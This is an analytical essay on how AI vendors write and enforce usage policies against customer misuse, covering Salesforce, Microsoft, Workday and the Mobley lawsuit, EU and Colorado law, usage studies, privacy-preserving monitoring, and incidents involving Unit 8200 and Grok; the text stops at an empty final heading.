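Under the 5 August 2025 version of its usage policy, Salesforce (2025) lets customers use its AI in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a human makes the final decision and considers factors beyond the AI's recommendation. The customer must also be open about the AI's role and give the people affected a right to an explanation, including the main reasons for the decision. In payday lending, Salesforce forbids this use even if a human makes the final decision.

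Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, has the AI grade them, and asks a recruiter to read the best 50. A human chooses who gets the job, but the other 950 applicants are rejected on the AI's grade alone. The policy's purpose suggests that this is a breach. The employer could reply that the final decision is the hire, and the policy's wording doesn't settle the question.

Salesforce also forbids "explicitly predicting, or categorizing based on" a protected characteristic, including age, gender, health and financial status. Selecting people by postcode probably doesn't break this rule, because of the word "explicitly", and no clause in the AI policy directly addresses discrimination by effect. Read literally, though, the rule forbids a campaign for men's shoes, which is Rob Katz's example of a good reason to tick the gender box in Salesforce's segment builder. Salesforce presumably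 doesn't mean to ban such campaigns, but the text doesn't make that clear.

The rule has an exception for finding and reducing bias in Salesforce's AI. The exception doesn't clearly cover an employer that wants to use the AI to check its own recruiters for bias, though that is one of the better reasons to process such data.

Several other bans resemble the prohibitions in the EU AI Act, including those on social scoring and on predicting crime from someone's personality. The ban on inferring emotions at work is wider than the Act's because it isn't limited to biometric data. It also covers judging an employee's mood from written messages.

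Like Katz, the policy lets customers use the AI to summarise a professional's notes but not to give professional advice. It also requires a qualified person to review the output.

Salesforce customers must tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, unless a human is involved in the exchange. They also may not pass off AI content as human work. A salesperson who sends an AI-written email under their own name without reading it arguably breaks the second rule, although Salesforce sells its AI partly to draft such emails.

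### Microsoft's code and Workday's switches

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct goes further than Salesforce's policy by requiring customers that build an application on Microsoft's AI to add strong technical controls to reduce misuse beyond its intended purpose. These customers must also test the application continuously and give users a way to report abuse. A vendor that builds a recruitment feature on a model rented from Microsoft therefore has a contractual duty to build guardrails against misuse by its own customers.

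Microsoft is vaguer about consequential decisions. Its code prohibits applications that may affect someone's job, finances or rights from making decisions without "appropriate human oversight". Microsoft doesn't require the human to look beyond the AI's recommendation, as Salesforce does, or give the person affected a right to an explanation. The code is also more permissive than the application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which Microsoft asks customers to avoid such uses. A customer that used Copilot to help choose whom to hire, with a manager supervising, would be ignoring the card's advice but might well comply with the code.

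Other clauses in Microsoft's code are very broad. One bars customers from using the services in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organisations or society. Turning down a job applicant harms the applicant in an ordinary sense, so nobody can follow this rule literally. Its breadth lets Microsoft act against uses it didn't anticipate, but an honest customer can learn almost nothing from it about which uses are allowed.

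The recruitment software vendor Workday describes a similar division of labour, but bases it on customers' control over the product's settings. In a declaration cited in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday states that customers of its recruiting service may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features, including those with AI. This argument puts the risk on customers because they chose the settings, whereas a usage policy does so because they agreed to follow its rules. The choice of settings matters less if customers can't tell how a setting affects different groups of applicants.

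### What happens after a breach

Salesforce treats any violation of its AI policy as a material breach of the customer's main contract, which normally allows Salesforce to end the contract. Microsoft can withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Neither company's document includes figures on how many customers have lost access or why.

Suspensions are probably rare for business customers, because the vendor loses revenue and the penalty is often out of proportion to the breach. A company that keeps all its sales records in Salesforce could hardly operate without them, and few people would want it to lose them because one recruiter used an AI feature to rank applicants. A vendor that finds a breach is more likely to ask the customer to stop, which leaves no public trace. Whether it finds the breach depends on what it can see of actual use. Switching off only the misused feature would be a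 more believable threat than ending the contract.

The people with the strongest reason to complain about misuse usually can't enforce the policy. If a recruiter breaks the policy by using AI to rank applicants, the applicants aren't parties to the contract and may not know that it exists. Microsoft's code of conduct directs customers to a portal for reporting abuse, but a customer is unlikely to report itself.

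How well usage policies deter misuse is largely guesswork. Vendors could provide better evidence at little expense by publishing yearly counts of the warnings and suspensions they issue under each rule.

### Whether the vendor shares responsibility

A customer that breaks the usage policy is clearly responsible for what follows, but the vendor may share that responsibility. The argument is that the vendor could foresee the misuse, could have made it harder at reasonable cost, and controlled something relevant that the customer did not.

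Being able to foresee a misuse can't by itself make a vendor responsible for it. Almost anyone could predict that a recruiter would use a general writing assistant to rank applicants. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin describes an employer that sorts its workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker could easily have foreseen this, but hardly anyone would hold it responsible.

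A writing assistant that refused to rank job applicants would lose much less of its usefulness than a spreadsheet that refused to sort dates, which would be useless to millions of people. The assistant would also wrongly refuse some harmless requests. Vendors can impose such limits on mass-market products, as Microsoft did when it stopped Copilot from evaluating participants in Teams meetings for all users. How many wrongful refusals are acceptable depends on the harm being prevented, and losing a job for a bad reason is serious enough to justify a fair number.

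The argument depends most on its third premise. A spreadsheet sorts by whatever column the employer picks, so the employer controls the result. With the writing assistant, the recruiter chooses to ask for a ranking, but the model produces it. The vendor chose that model, wrote its instructions and could have tested it on thousands of matched CVs. Lin gives an example of such control, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Blaming only the employers in that case would be very strange.

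Vendors can reply that the customer knows its own business and the law that applies to it. This reply is strong when the problem is the customer's choice of criteria. Only the haulage company knows whether a job requires a lorry licence, and a vendor that tried to judge would often get it wrong. The reply is much weaker when the problem is a pattern in the model's output, which the vendor is better placed to detect. In June 2026 the court in Lin's case held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so Workday doesn't have to give it to the applicants suing it. A vendor that keeps the best evidence about a risk confidential, even if the law entitles it to, can hardly tell outsiders to judge that risk for themselves.

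A second reply is that general tools have too many uses for their makers to answer for all of them. This is true, and it is why the makers of spreadsheets and email programs are easy to excuse. But a general writing assistant, unlike a spreadsheet, supplies the judgement itself when someone asks for one. Its vendor has a limited duty because it can't test every use, but it must still deal with the few uses that are both predictable and serious.

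The objection that vendors should not police lawful business is somewhat persuasive against parts of Salesforce's policy. Payday lending is legal in many places, and a payday lender may reasonably ask why its software supplier has singled it out. Salesforce can also change the policy with immediate effect by posting a new version, and such terms give a vendor with a large market share considerable power over its customers. But the objection does not apply to rules against unlawful discrimination, because customers have no right to discriminate unlawfully.

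On balance, the argument holds for predictable and serious misuse in which the model makes the judgement, but it fails, or nearly fails, when a customer brings its own discriminatory rule and the software only applies it. A customer who asks a feature to remove everyone over 50 is using it much like the employer with the spreadsheet, although the vendor could easily refuse that request and so bears some blame.

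### How European and Colorado law divide the burden

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a customer that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that used a general office assistant to screen job applicants, against the vendor's stated purpose, might then have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate and supply the necessary information unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

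Article 25 makes sense insofar as the customer alone chose the new purpose. It fits the third premise badly, because an employer can't document a model it has never been able to inspect. The vendor is the one company that could help, and its exclusion clause frees it from having to. As a result, careful employers may avoid such uses, and only careless ones may take on the duties.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The new date applies to both providers and deployers. Both must already support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that Data Protection Report's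 *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as only slightly changed. Training might help a recruiter who doesn't realise that ranking applicants is outside the product's purpose.

Colorado has moved away from requiring vendors to prevent discrimination in advance. Its first AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, along with annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature dropped these requirements after critics argued they would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will take effect on 1 January 2027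 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, developers must still document and communicate the categories of training data and the system's limits. They must also keep compliance records for three years. The repealed law required considerably more. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers would have had to provide information about foreseeable uses and known inappropriate ones, and report known discrimination risks to deployers and the state attorney general within 90 days. Those disclosures would have given customers some of the knowledge that vendors tend to assume they have.

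Under Colorado's new AI law, developers and deployers can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Mondaq adds that a clause indemnifying a party for its own violations is void, so a vendor can't make customers pay for the vendor's own breach. A vendor can still use its policy to state what a product is for, and has good reason to, since liability depends on the intended use. Goodwin suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the risk assessments that the law no longer requires. That seems plausible for large vendors, but much depends on how actively the attorney general enforces the law, since no one else can. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

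### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a vendor's responsibility began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected each time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another was at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

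Mobley's complaint concerns proxies as well as automation. His CV says he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Many of the jobs also required a personality test that he believes puts people with depression at a disadvantage.

US law forbids discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. After the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint, he filed a new one with several theories. In July 2024 Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to it the employer's traditional task of rejecting or advancing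 applicants. She found it irrelevant that software did the work, because otherwise employers could avoid the law by delegating their decisions to a program.

At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She allowed his claims of discrimination by effect but dismissed those of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect isn't the same as intending it. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers, because Mobley hadn't identified an employer that discriminated against him or alleged that Workday knew of the discrimination.

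The court in *Mobley* dismissed the claim of aiding and abetting, which is the closest to responsibility for a customer's misuse. The surviving claims concern a tool doing roughly what its vendor sold it to do. *Mobley* is therefore a serious warning to vendors of screening software, but it is much less relevant to a vendor whose general assistant a recruiter uses for screening in violation of the usage policy. That vendor could argue that it never agreed to act for the employer in hiring, and its usage policy would be good evidence.

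In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. The order describes Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday maintained that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's own description of the feature, and added that Mobley's theory covers taking part in a decision, not only rejecting people automatically. So a rule that a human makes the final decision, like the one in Salesforce's policy, may not protect a vendor whose software grades candidates.

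The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley's claims (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Three more named plaintiffs later joined him, adding claims under California law and claims of sex discrimination. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the California claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under these claims Workday can be held directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can sue under federal age discrimination law over practices that have a discriminatory effect.

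On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that they accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications.

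If each application independently had a one in 13 chance of success, about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. The real share is probably higher, because a person brings the same strengths and weaknesses to every application. With so many applicants, some people will have records like Mobley's even if the software is fair. His rejections were a good reason to let the case go forward, but they can't prove discrimination on their own.

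Workday opposed the class action on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions in question. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people in the group.

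Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is not strong evidence that the features were harmless, because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of applicants. They joined the case because employers had rejected them, and most applications fail anyway, so one would expect similar results from both groups of employers even if the features did some harm. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after a feature was switched on.

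The plaintiffs may be unable to run that test. Workday says the data the parties exchanged doesn't include age, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse it. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

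## How actual use departs from intended use after release

A vendor can enforce its usage policy only against misuse it knows about. Much misuse starts after release, as customers and their staff settle into habits the vendor didn't plan for. Unplanned use isn't always harmful. For example, a recruiter with dyslexia might use an email feature to simplify memos. Actual use departs from intended use for three reasons: users find new purposes, customers connect the feature to other data and software, and the vendor changes the model or the product around it.

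New users often bring new purposes. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen et al., 2025) compared how people used Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot in January and September 2025. By September, programming was less common and conversations about society, culture and history were more common. The paper suggests that existing users had probably broadened their habits and that less technical people had joined. A business vendor's first hundred customers are likely to be enthusiasts, so studying them may reveal little about how the next thousand will use the product.

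Customers can turn a feature into something the vendor never reviewed by connecting it to company systems. OpenAI's business customers can add plugins, which give its assistant reusable instructions and access to company data. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives the example of a sales plugin that combines a team's playbook with its customer records. A similar connection to an applicant database would let a writing assistant search and sort applicants. At the 10% of firms that use OpenAI's products most intensively, 21% of active users use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. The number of people in recruiting who use Codex, an agent that first became popular among programmers, has grown 41-fold since February 2026, although this may reflect a very small starting number.

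Vendors also widen the gap between intended and actual use when they change their products. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involved images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The share had been climbing since the start of the year, so the new model can't be the whole cause. Changing the product around a model can matter as much as changing the model. Anthropic (2026) found that people writing a blog post typically go through 13 rounds with the model in its chat products, but type a single prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. A vendor that turns a chat feature into an agent may therefore remove most of the chances a user would have had to notice a problem.

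### What the large usage studies measure

For *It's About Time*, Microsoft's researchers sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, or 37.5 million in all. Software removed personal details, and classifiers then labeled each conversation with a topic (such as "Health and Fitness") and an intent (such as searching or getting advice). No researcher read the conversations. Announcing the study, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) add that the system extracts only a summary of each one.

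Health was the third most common topic overall, after technology and work. On phones it came first at every hour of the day and in every month. People mostly searched for information, but requests for health advice were also among the ten most common combinations of topic and intent on phones. The study reports ranks rather than shares, so the top topic could account for a third of conversations or a tenth.

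Microsoft's follow-up study of health alone, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), sorted more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 into 12 main purposes. According to Microsoft, nearly one in five involved someone assessing personal symptoms. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) gives similar figures for ChatGPT. Health accounts for 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan and 11.6% in Brazil, with India and Nigeria in between, and 15% to 18% of those health conversations are questions about symptoms and health concerns. Multiplying the two gives roughly one or two conversations in every hundred, which is still a great many people when a product has more than a billion users. The true share may be higher, because some people phrase a worry about themselves as a general question.

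Whether any of this departs from intended use depends on what the vendor has said the product is for. A general consumer assistant has no narrow purpose, so someone who asks it about a headache isn't misusing it. For other vendors, the findings are mainly a warning that people will raise serious personal matters in any open text box.

The classifiers also detect only what their designers listed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers the same four countries, applied OpenAI's standard list of 24 topics and then used software to group the conversations without a list. The second method revealed religious questions, ways of earning money online and self-reflection, which the standard list had folded into broader categories. Microsoft's list for Copilot has the same weakness in detecting misuse. A manager asking which of five employees to dismiss and an employee asking how to request a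 pay rise would probably both fall under "Work and Career" with the intent of getting advice.

Anthropic classifies what the model produces as well as what people ask about. In its June 2026 study, 93% of conversations in its chat products produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Anthropic notes that "What an output is doesn't tell you what it's for", and used a second classifier to separate work from personal use and coursework. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. These categories are too broad to detect misuse, because ranking job applicants and ranking suppliers both count as work.

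### From consumers to business customers

Very little of this evidence concerns business features. Microsoft excluded all enterprise traffic and anyone signed in with a company or school account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs through September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business use.

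Some work shows up in consumer data, since "Work and Career" was the top topic on computers during office hours even without company accounts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't fully separate private and professional computing. It may also mean that employees use a personal account when their employer's tool refuses a task or doesn't exist, but the study can't distinguish these reasons.

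Consumers also differ from business users in whom they ask about. Between 46% and 64% of the ChatGPT health conversations in the four countries concerned the user's own health. If the advice is bad, those users at least know that they requested it. Business features mostly process information about other people, such as applicants or customers, and a study of what users want from a chatbot can't show how those people are affected.

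The best data on organisations is in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which links job titles to 17.4 million messages that employees of 1,764 organisations sent through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. For 973 of those organisations, software also sorted 8.7 million messages by task. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common tasks, but people also used the product for finance, legal work and many other tasks. Marketing staff sent more messages than executives, and early-career workers sent many more than senior ones.

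This helps vendors decide where to look. If junior employees send most of the messages, for example, a vendor shouldn't address its warnings only to managers. But nobody at OpenAI read the messages for the study, and a task such as "writing" includes both a rejection letter and the invented reasons for a rejection. ChatGPT Enterprise is also a general assistant, so the study can't measure how far people stray from the purpose of a specific feature. The data also leaves out the main concern for business software, the features that other vendors build on OpenAI's models.

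### Who holds the record of what people asked

Consumer companies can run such studies because the conversations pass through their systems and their terms allow the analysis. Vendors that sell to businesses often have neither the records nor permission to analyze them.

Salesforce's arrangements are typical. Its Einstein Trust Layer is a set of protections between its products and the language models they use. Under its zero retention rule, customer data isn't stored outside Salesforce or used to train the model. Prompts, answers and user feedback go into an audit trail in the customer's own Data Cloud. Salesforce describes this record as "fully under the customers' control" and expects customers to use it to discover and report incidents.

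Giving only the customer access to the record works well for most problems, but badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the AI insults a shopper, the customer has good reason to search the record and complain. But an employer that ranks applicants by age holds a complete record of what it did and is the only party that can open it. Salesforce also puts feedback buttons in its features so users can mark an answer as inaccurate or inappropriate, but a recruiter who wanted a discriminatory ranking and got one has no reason to press them.

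Under zero retention, a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but the model developer can't look back over several months of requests. Some misuse, such as a manager asking every week who contributed least, becomes apparent only over a period that long.

### Confidentiality against monitoring

Customers have good reasons to insist on these terms. A law firm's prompts contain its clients' secrets, and a manufacturer's may reveal a product it hasn't announced. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, noted that customers may not accept monitoring, perhaps because their work is commercially sensitive. The people described in the prompts could object too. If a vendor's staff check an employer's prompts for discrimination, more strangers see the job applicants' ages and health problems.

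European data protection law makes it harder for vendors to monitor customers. Javadi and colleagues point out that a vendor that monitors customers for its own purposes would probably become responsible for any personal data it processes in doing so. For sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, they think the vendor would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned. But it can't ask for consent beforehand, because it has to process the data in a prompt to find out whose it is. They think a law requiring monitoring could resolve this by supplying a legal basis other than consent. American law seems less of an obstacle. According to LawAI, federal communications privacy rules generally let companies monitor their services when necessary, although a vendor must still keep its contractual promises.

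Javadi and colleagues also identified a legal motive for vendors not to look for misuse. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that passively stored other people's content was generally not liable for illegal material until it learned of it. A vendor might therefore prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 weakened this motive by stating that a company doesn't lose the protection merely for investigating in good faith. It is also doubtful whether a vendor whose model writes the answers could claim the protection at all. The commercial motive is probably stronger, because a vendor that finds misuse has to confront a paying customer.

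Confidentiality is a strong argument against letting a vendor's employees read customers' prompts, but a much weaker one against collecting aggregate statistics on how customers use a feature. Most proposals for easing the conflict between confidentiality and monitoring try to produce such statistics without having employees read the prompts.

### Ways to monitor without reading every prompt

Vendors that charge by use already record who sends requests, when, and how large they are. Javadi and colleagues proposed searching these billing records for signs of misuse. In facial recognition, their example, a very high rate of requests may mean that a customer is watching a whole population, and many searches for the same face may mean that it is tracking one person. Some signs require the vendor to examine content as well, such as when a customer looks for faces and protest placards in the same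 pictures. These signs give the vendor a reason to ask the customer what it is doing, but none of them proves misuse.

One proposed way to detect misuse that nobody has predicted is to compare each customer's activity with its own past activity and with that of other customers. The comparison with other customers assumes that most of them behave properly. If half of all employers used a writing assistant to rank applicants, that use would not look unusual.

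The 2021 follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, tested parts of the idea. Grouping the numerical codes that software derives from faces showed promise for estimating how many different people a service had processed, which is a step towards recognising mass surveillance. Grouping customers by their patterns of use separated common behaviour from unusual behaviour. The first method still requires the vendor to handle biometric data, so it eases the privacy problem less than using billing records does.

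The approach should also work for some business features. Suppose an email-drafting feature usually returns about 150 words, but one customer sends it 300 long attachments in an afternoon and gets back two or three characters for each. Without opening any of the documents, the vendor can conclude that the customer is almost certainly scoring them. It can't tell whether they are job applications or supplier bids. It also won't notice a recruiter who compares six applications in one request, because that looks like ordinary use.

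Another approach processes the content of conversations but shows people only aggregate results. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without personal details. It groups similar summaries, labels the groups, and discards those that come from too few conversations or accounts. Analysts see the labels and sizes of the remaining groups. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, which shows that such a system can help with enforcement if the company keeps a way to trace a group back to its accounts.

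Discarding usage patterns shared by few customers protects privacy but hides rare misuse. For example, a vendor with 3,000 customers might suppress any pattern found at fewer than 50 of them. It would then detect customers using its email feature to rank applicants if 5% of them (150) did so, but not if 1% (30) did. Lowering the threshold would reveal rarer misuse but make individual customers easier to recognise.

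Usage totals are probably enough to improve a feature. A vendor that learns that 2% of requests to its email feature are for rankings can add a refusal or a warning, and tell its product reviewers, without knowing which customers are responsible. To suspend a customer under the usage policy, it has to know who did what. Vendors might get further by separating these aims in their contracts, with routine permission to count requests and a right to inspect a specific customer's records only when there is evidence of serious misuse. Few customers would mind the counting, and the inspection right at least resembles the familiar audit clauses in software licences.

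The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, notes that monitoring after release is already common for products whose safety the public depends on, such as drugs. To monitor AI in the same way, regulators and civil society would need information that is scattered among model developers, vendors and customers. At present they often rely on journalists instead.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

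In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

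After the report, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, citing its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without opening the ministry's data. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information Microsoft couldn't reach because of its promises to customers.

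This case concerns infrastructure more than an AI feature. Storage has no stated purpose comparable to summarising a meeting, and a cloud company knows less about what a customer stores than a vendor knows about a feature it designed. Still, Microsoft already held the records that supported the reporting, and once somebody had told it where to look, it could confirm the misuse without reading any content. This suggests that the confidentiality of customer data was only part of the obstacle to detecting the misuse.

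The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in processing the data.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok also operates inside the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures that other people had posted, and users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Some of the pictures were of children. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so this misuse was foreseeable, but the rule alone did not prevent it.

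The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined only the images, not the requests, so its estimate doesn't show how many were edits made without the consent of the person pictured.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse them, but subscribers still could. On 14 January it announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, even though many of the requests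 stated that the person had not consented. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January.

Outsiders could measure this misuse because Grok published its images on X, where anyone could collect a sample. But a business feature returns its answers inside the customer's own systems, so if an employer used such a feature to insult applicants or sort them by age, outsiders would have nothing to sample. The public would probably find out only from an employee or a lawsuit.

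### What incident reports count

In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates problems that researchers and others report, received over 11,000 submissions. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft gives the following breakdown of cases:

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Information disclosure (someone could see data they shouldn't) | 21.3% |
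| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else) | 7.8% |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining more access than permitted) | 5.6% |
| Remote code execution (running one's own program on another's machine) | 5.0% |
| Microsoft could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Five smaller categories together | 7.4% |

About 40% of the cases involved no vulnerability, no safety harm or nothing Microsoft could reproduce. Microsoft attributes the 28% partly to researchers still learning what its programme covers. Most of the rest are ordinary security problems. Only the 13% labelled AI-derived harm seem likely to include much misuse by customers. If the shares apply to the 600 or so full cases, that is around 80 cases in a year for a company with many millions of users.

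Misuse may still be common, because the people who send such reports mostly look for flaws that let an attacker do something forbidden. A recruiter who asks Copilot to rank applicants exploits no flaw, and the applicants can't report a ranking they never see. The number of reports also depends on how many people look for flaws and how much they can earn by finding them. Salesforce has spent more than $23 million on rewards for people who find vulnerabilities in its products. A company that doubled such rewards would probably receive more reports even if its products had become safer.

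Microsoft says the submissions most often concern malicious use, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and command injection (getting software to run smuggled instructions). Discrimination isn't on the list. It may be rare, or the people who could notice it may not know about the centre or think of discrimination as a security problem.

To estimate how common misuse is, a vendor would need a random sample of requests and someone to compare each with the feature's stated purpose. Customers could volunteer their logs for this, with names removed. Those that agreed would probably misuse the feature less than others, so the result would be a minimum estimate, but it would still be more informative than a count of complaints.

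## How companies review features for misuse across many products

If a vendor learns after release that recruiters are using its writing assistant to rank applicants, it can make the assistant refuse to do so, but other teams at the company may be building features with the same weakness. Large vendors try to catch such problems through product review, an internal process that assesses each feature's risks and sets conditions before and after its release.

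Product review differs from other checks mainly in considering what authorised users will do with a feature's output. Security testers try to find out whether an attacker can break in or extract data, lawyers check whether the product complies with the law, and outside auditors compare the company or its product with a published standard. A meeting assistant could pass all these checks and still tell a manager which participant seemed least committed, because the manager is an authorised user and the question is probably legal. A product reviewer should ask what the manager will do with the answer.

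Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* reports that several of the company's AI products have earned certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is evidence that Salesforce has a process for dealing with AI risks, but it doesn't show that a particular feature is hard to misuse.

In practice the checks overlap. At Salesforce, higher-risk generative features need approval from the security, ethics and product legal teams, among others.

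### The steps of a review

The review starts with a form. According to Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI*, the company first establishes what the AI will do, who it is for and what data it uses. Questions of fact work better here than questions of judgement. For example, a team that wants to launch a feature for summarising recorded job interviews next month has a reason to say the feature isn't risky, but it can hardly deny that the feature processes recordings of job applicants.

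Companies use the answers to decide how much attention a feature gets. A tool that suggests names for meeting rooms may need only a few standard safeguards, but a specialist should review one that summarizes job interviews, because the summaries can affect who gets hired.

The specialist and the team then list the ways people could misuse the feature. A recruiter could ask it to rank the candidates, or someone could search old summaries for mentions of pregnancy. A customer could also pass the summaries to a program that rejects people automatically. The list depends heavily on what they can imagine, so Microsoft also uses customer feedback, past incidents and outside research.

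Next, the reviewers score each risk twice, once without guardrails and once with them. Salesforce calls the results inherent and residual risk, and bases its scores on severity and frequency. Suppose the reviewers rate severity and frequency from one to five and multiply the ratings. Ranking candidates might get four for severity and five for frequency, for an inherent score of 20. If a refusal would lower the frequency to two, the residual score is eight.

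The reduction of two for a refusal is a guess, and the team that built the refusal will tend to be optimistic about how well it works. Testing should replace the guess with evidence. A warning would probably deserve a much smaller reduction, since telling personnel and banking professionals about an AI's bias made no measurable difference to whether they followed its advice.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may attach conditions. Microsoft first released Copilot Health, which answers health questions, only to selected US adults because they matched the people in its user research. Microsoft's rules also require teams that deploy another company's AI application to record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw a problem.

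The review should continue after release, because some faults are discovered only then. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in customers' audit logs. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way, and fixed the fault. An incomplete log can also hide misuse by a customer's own staff.

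### Ten reviews a working day at Microsoft

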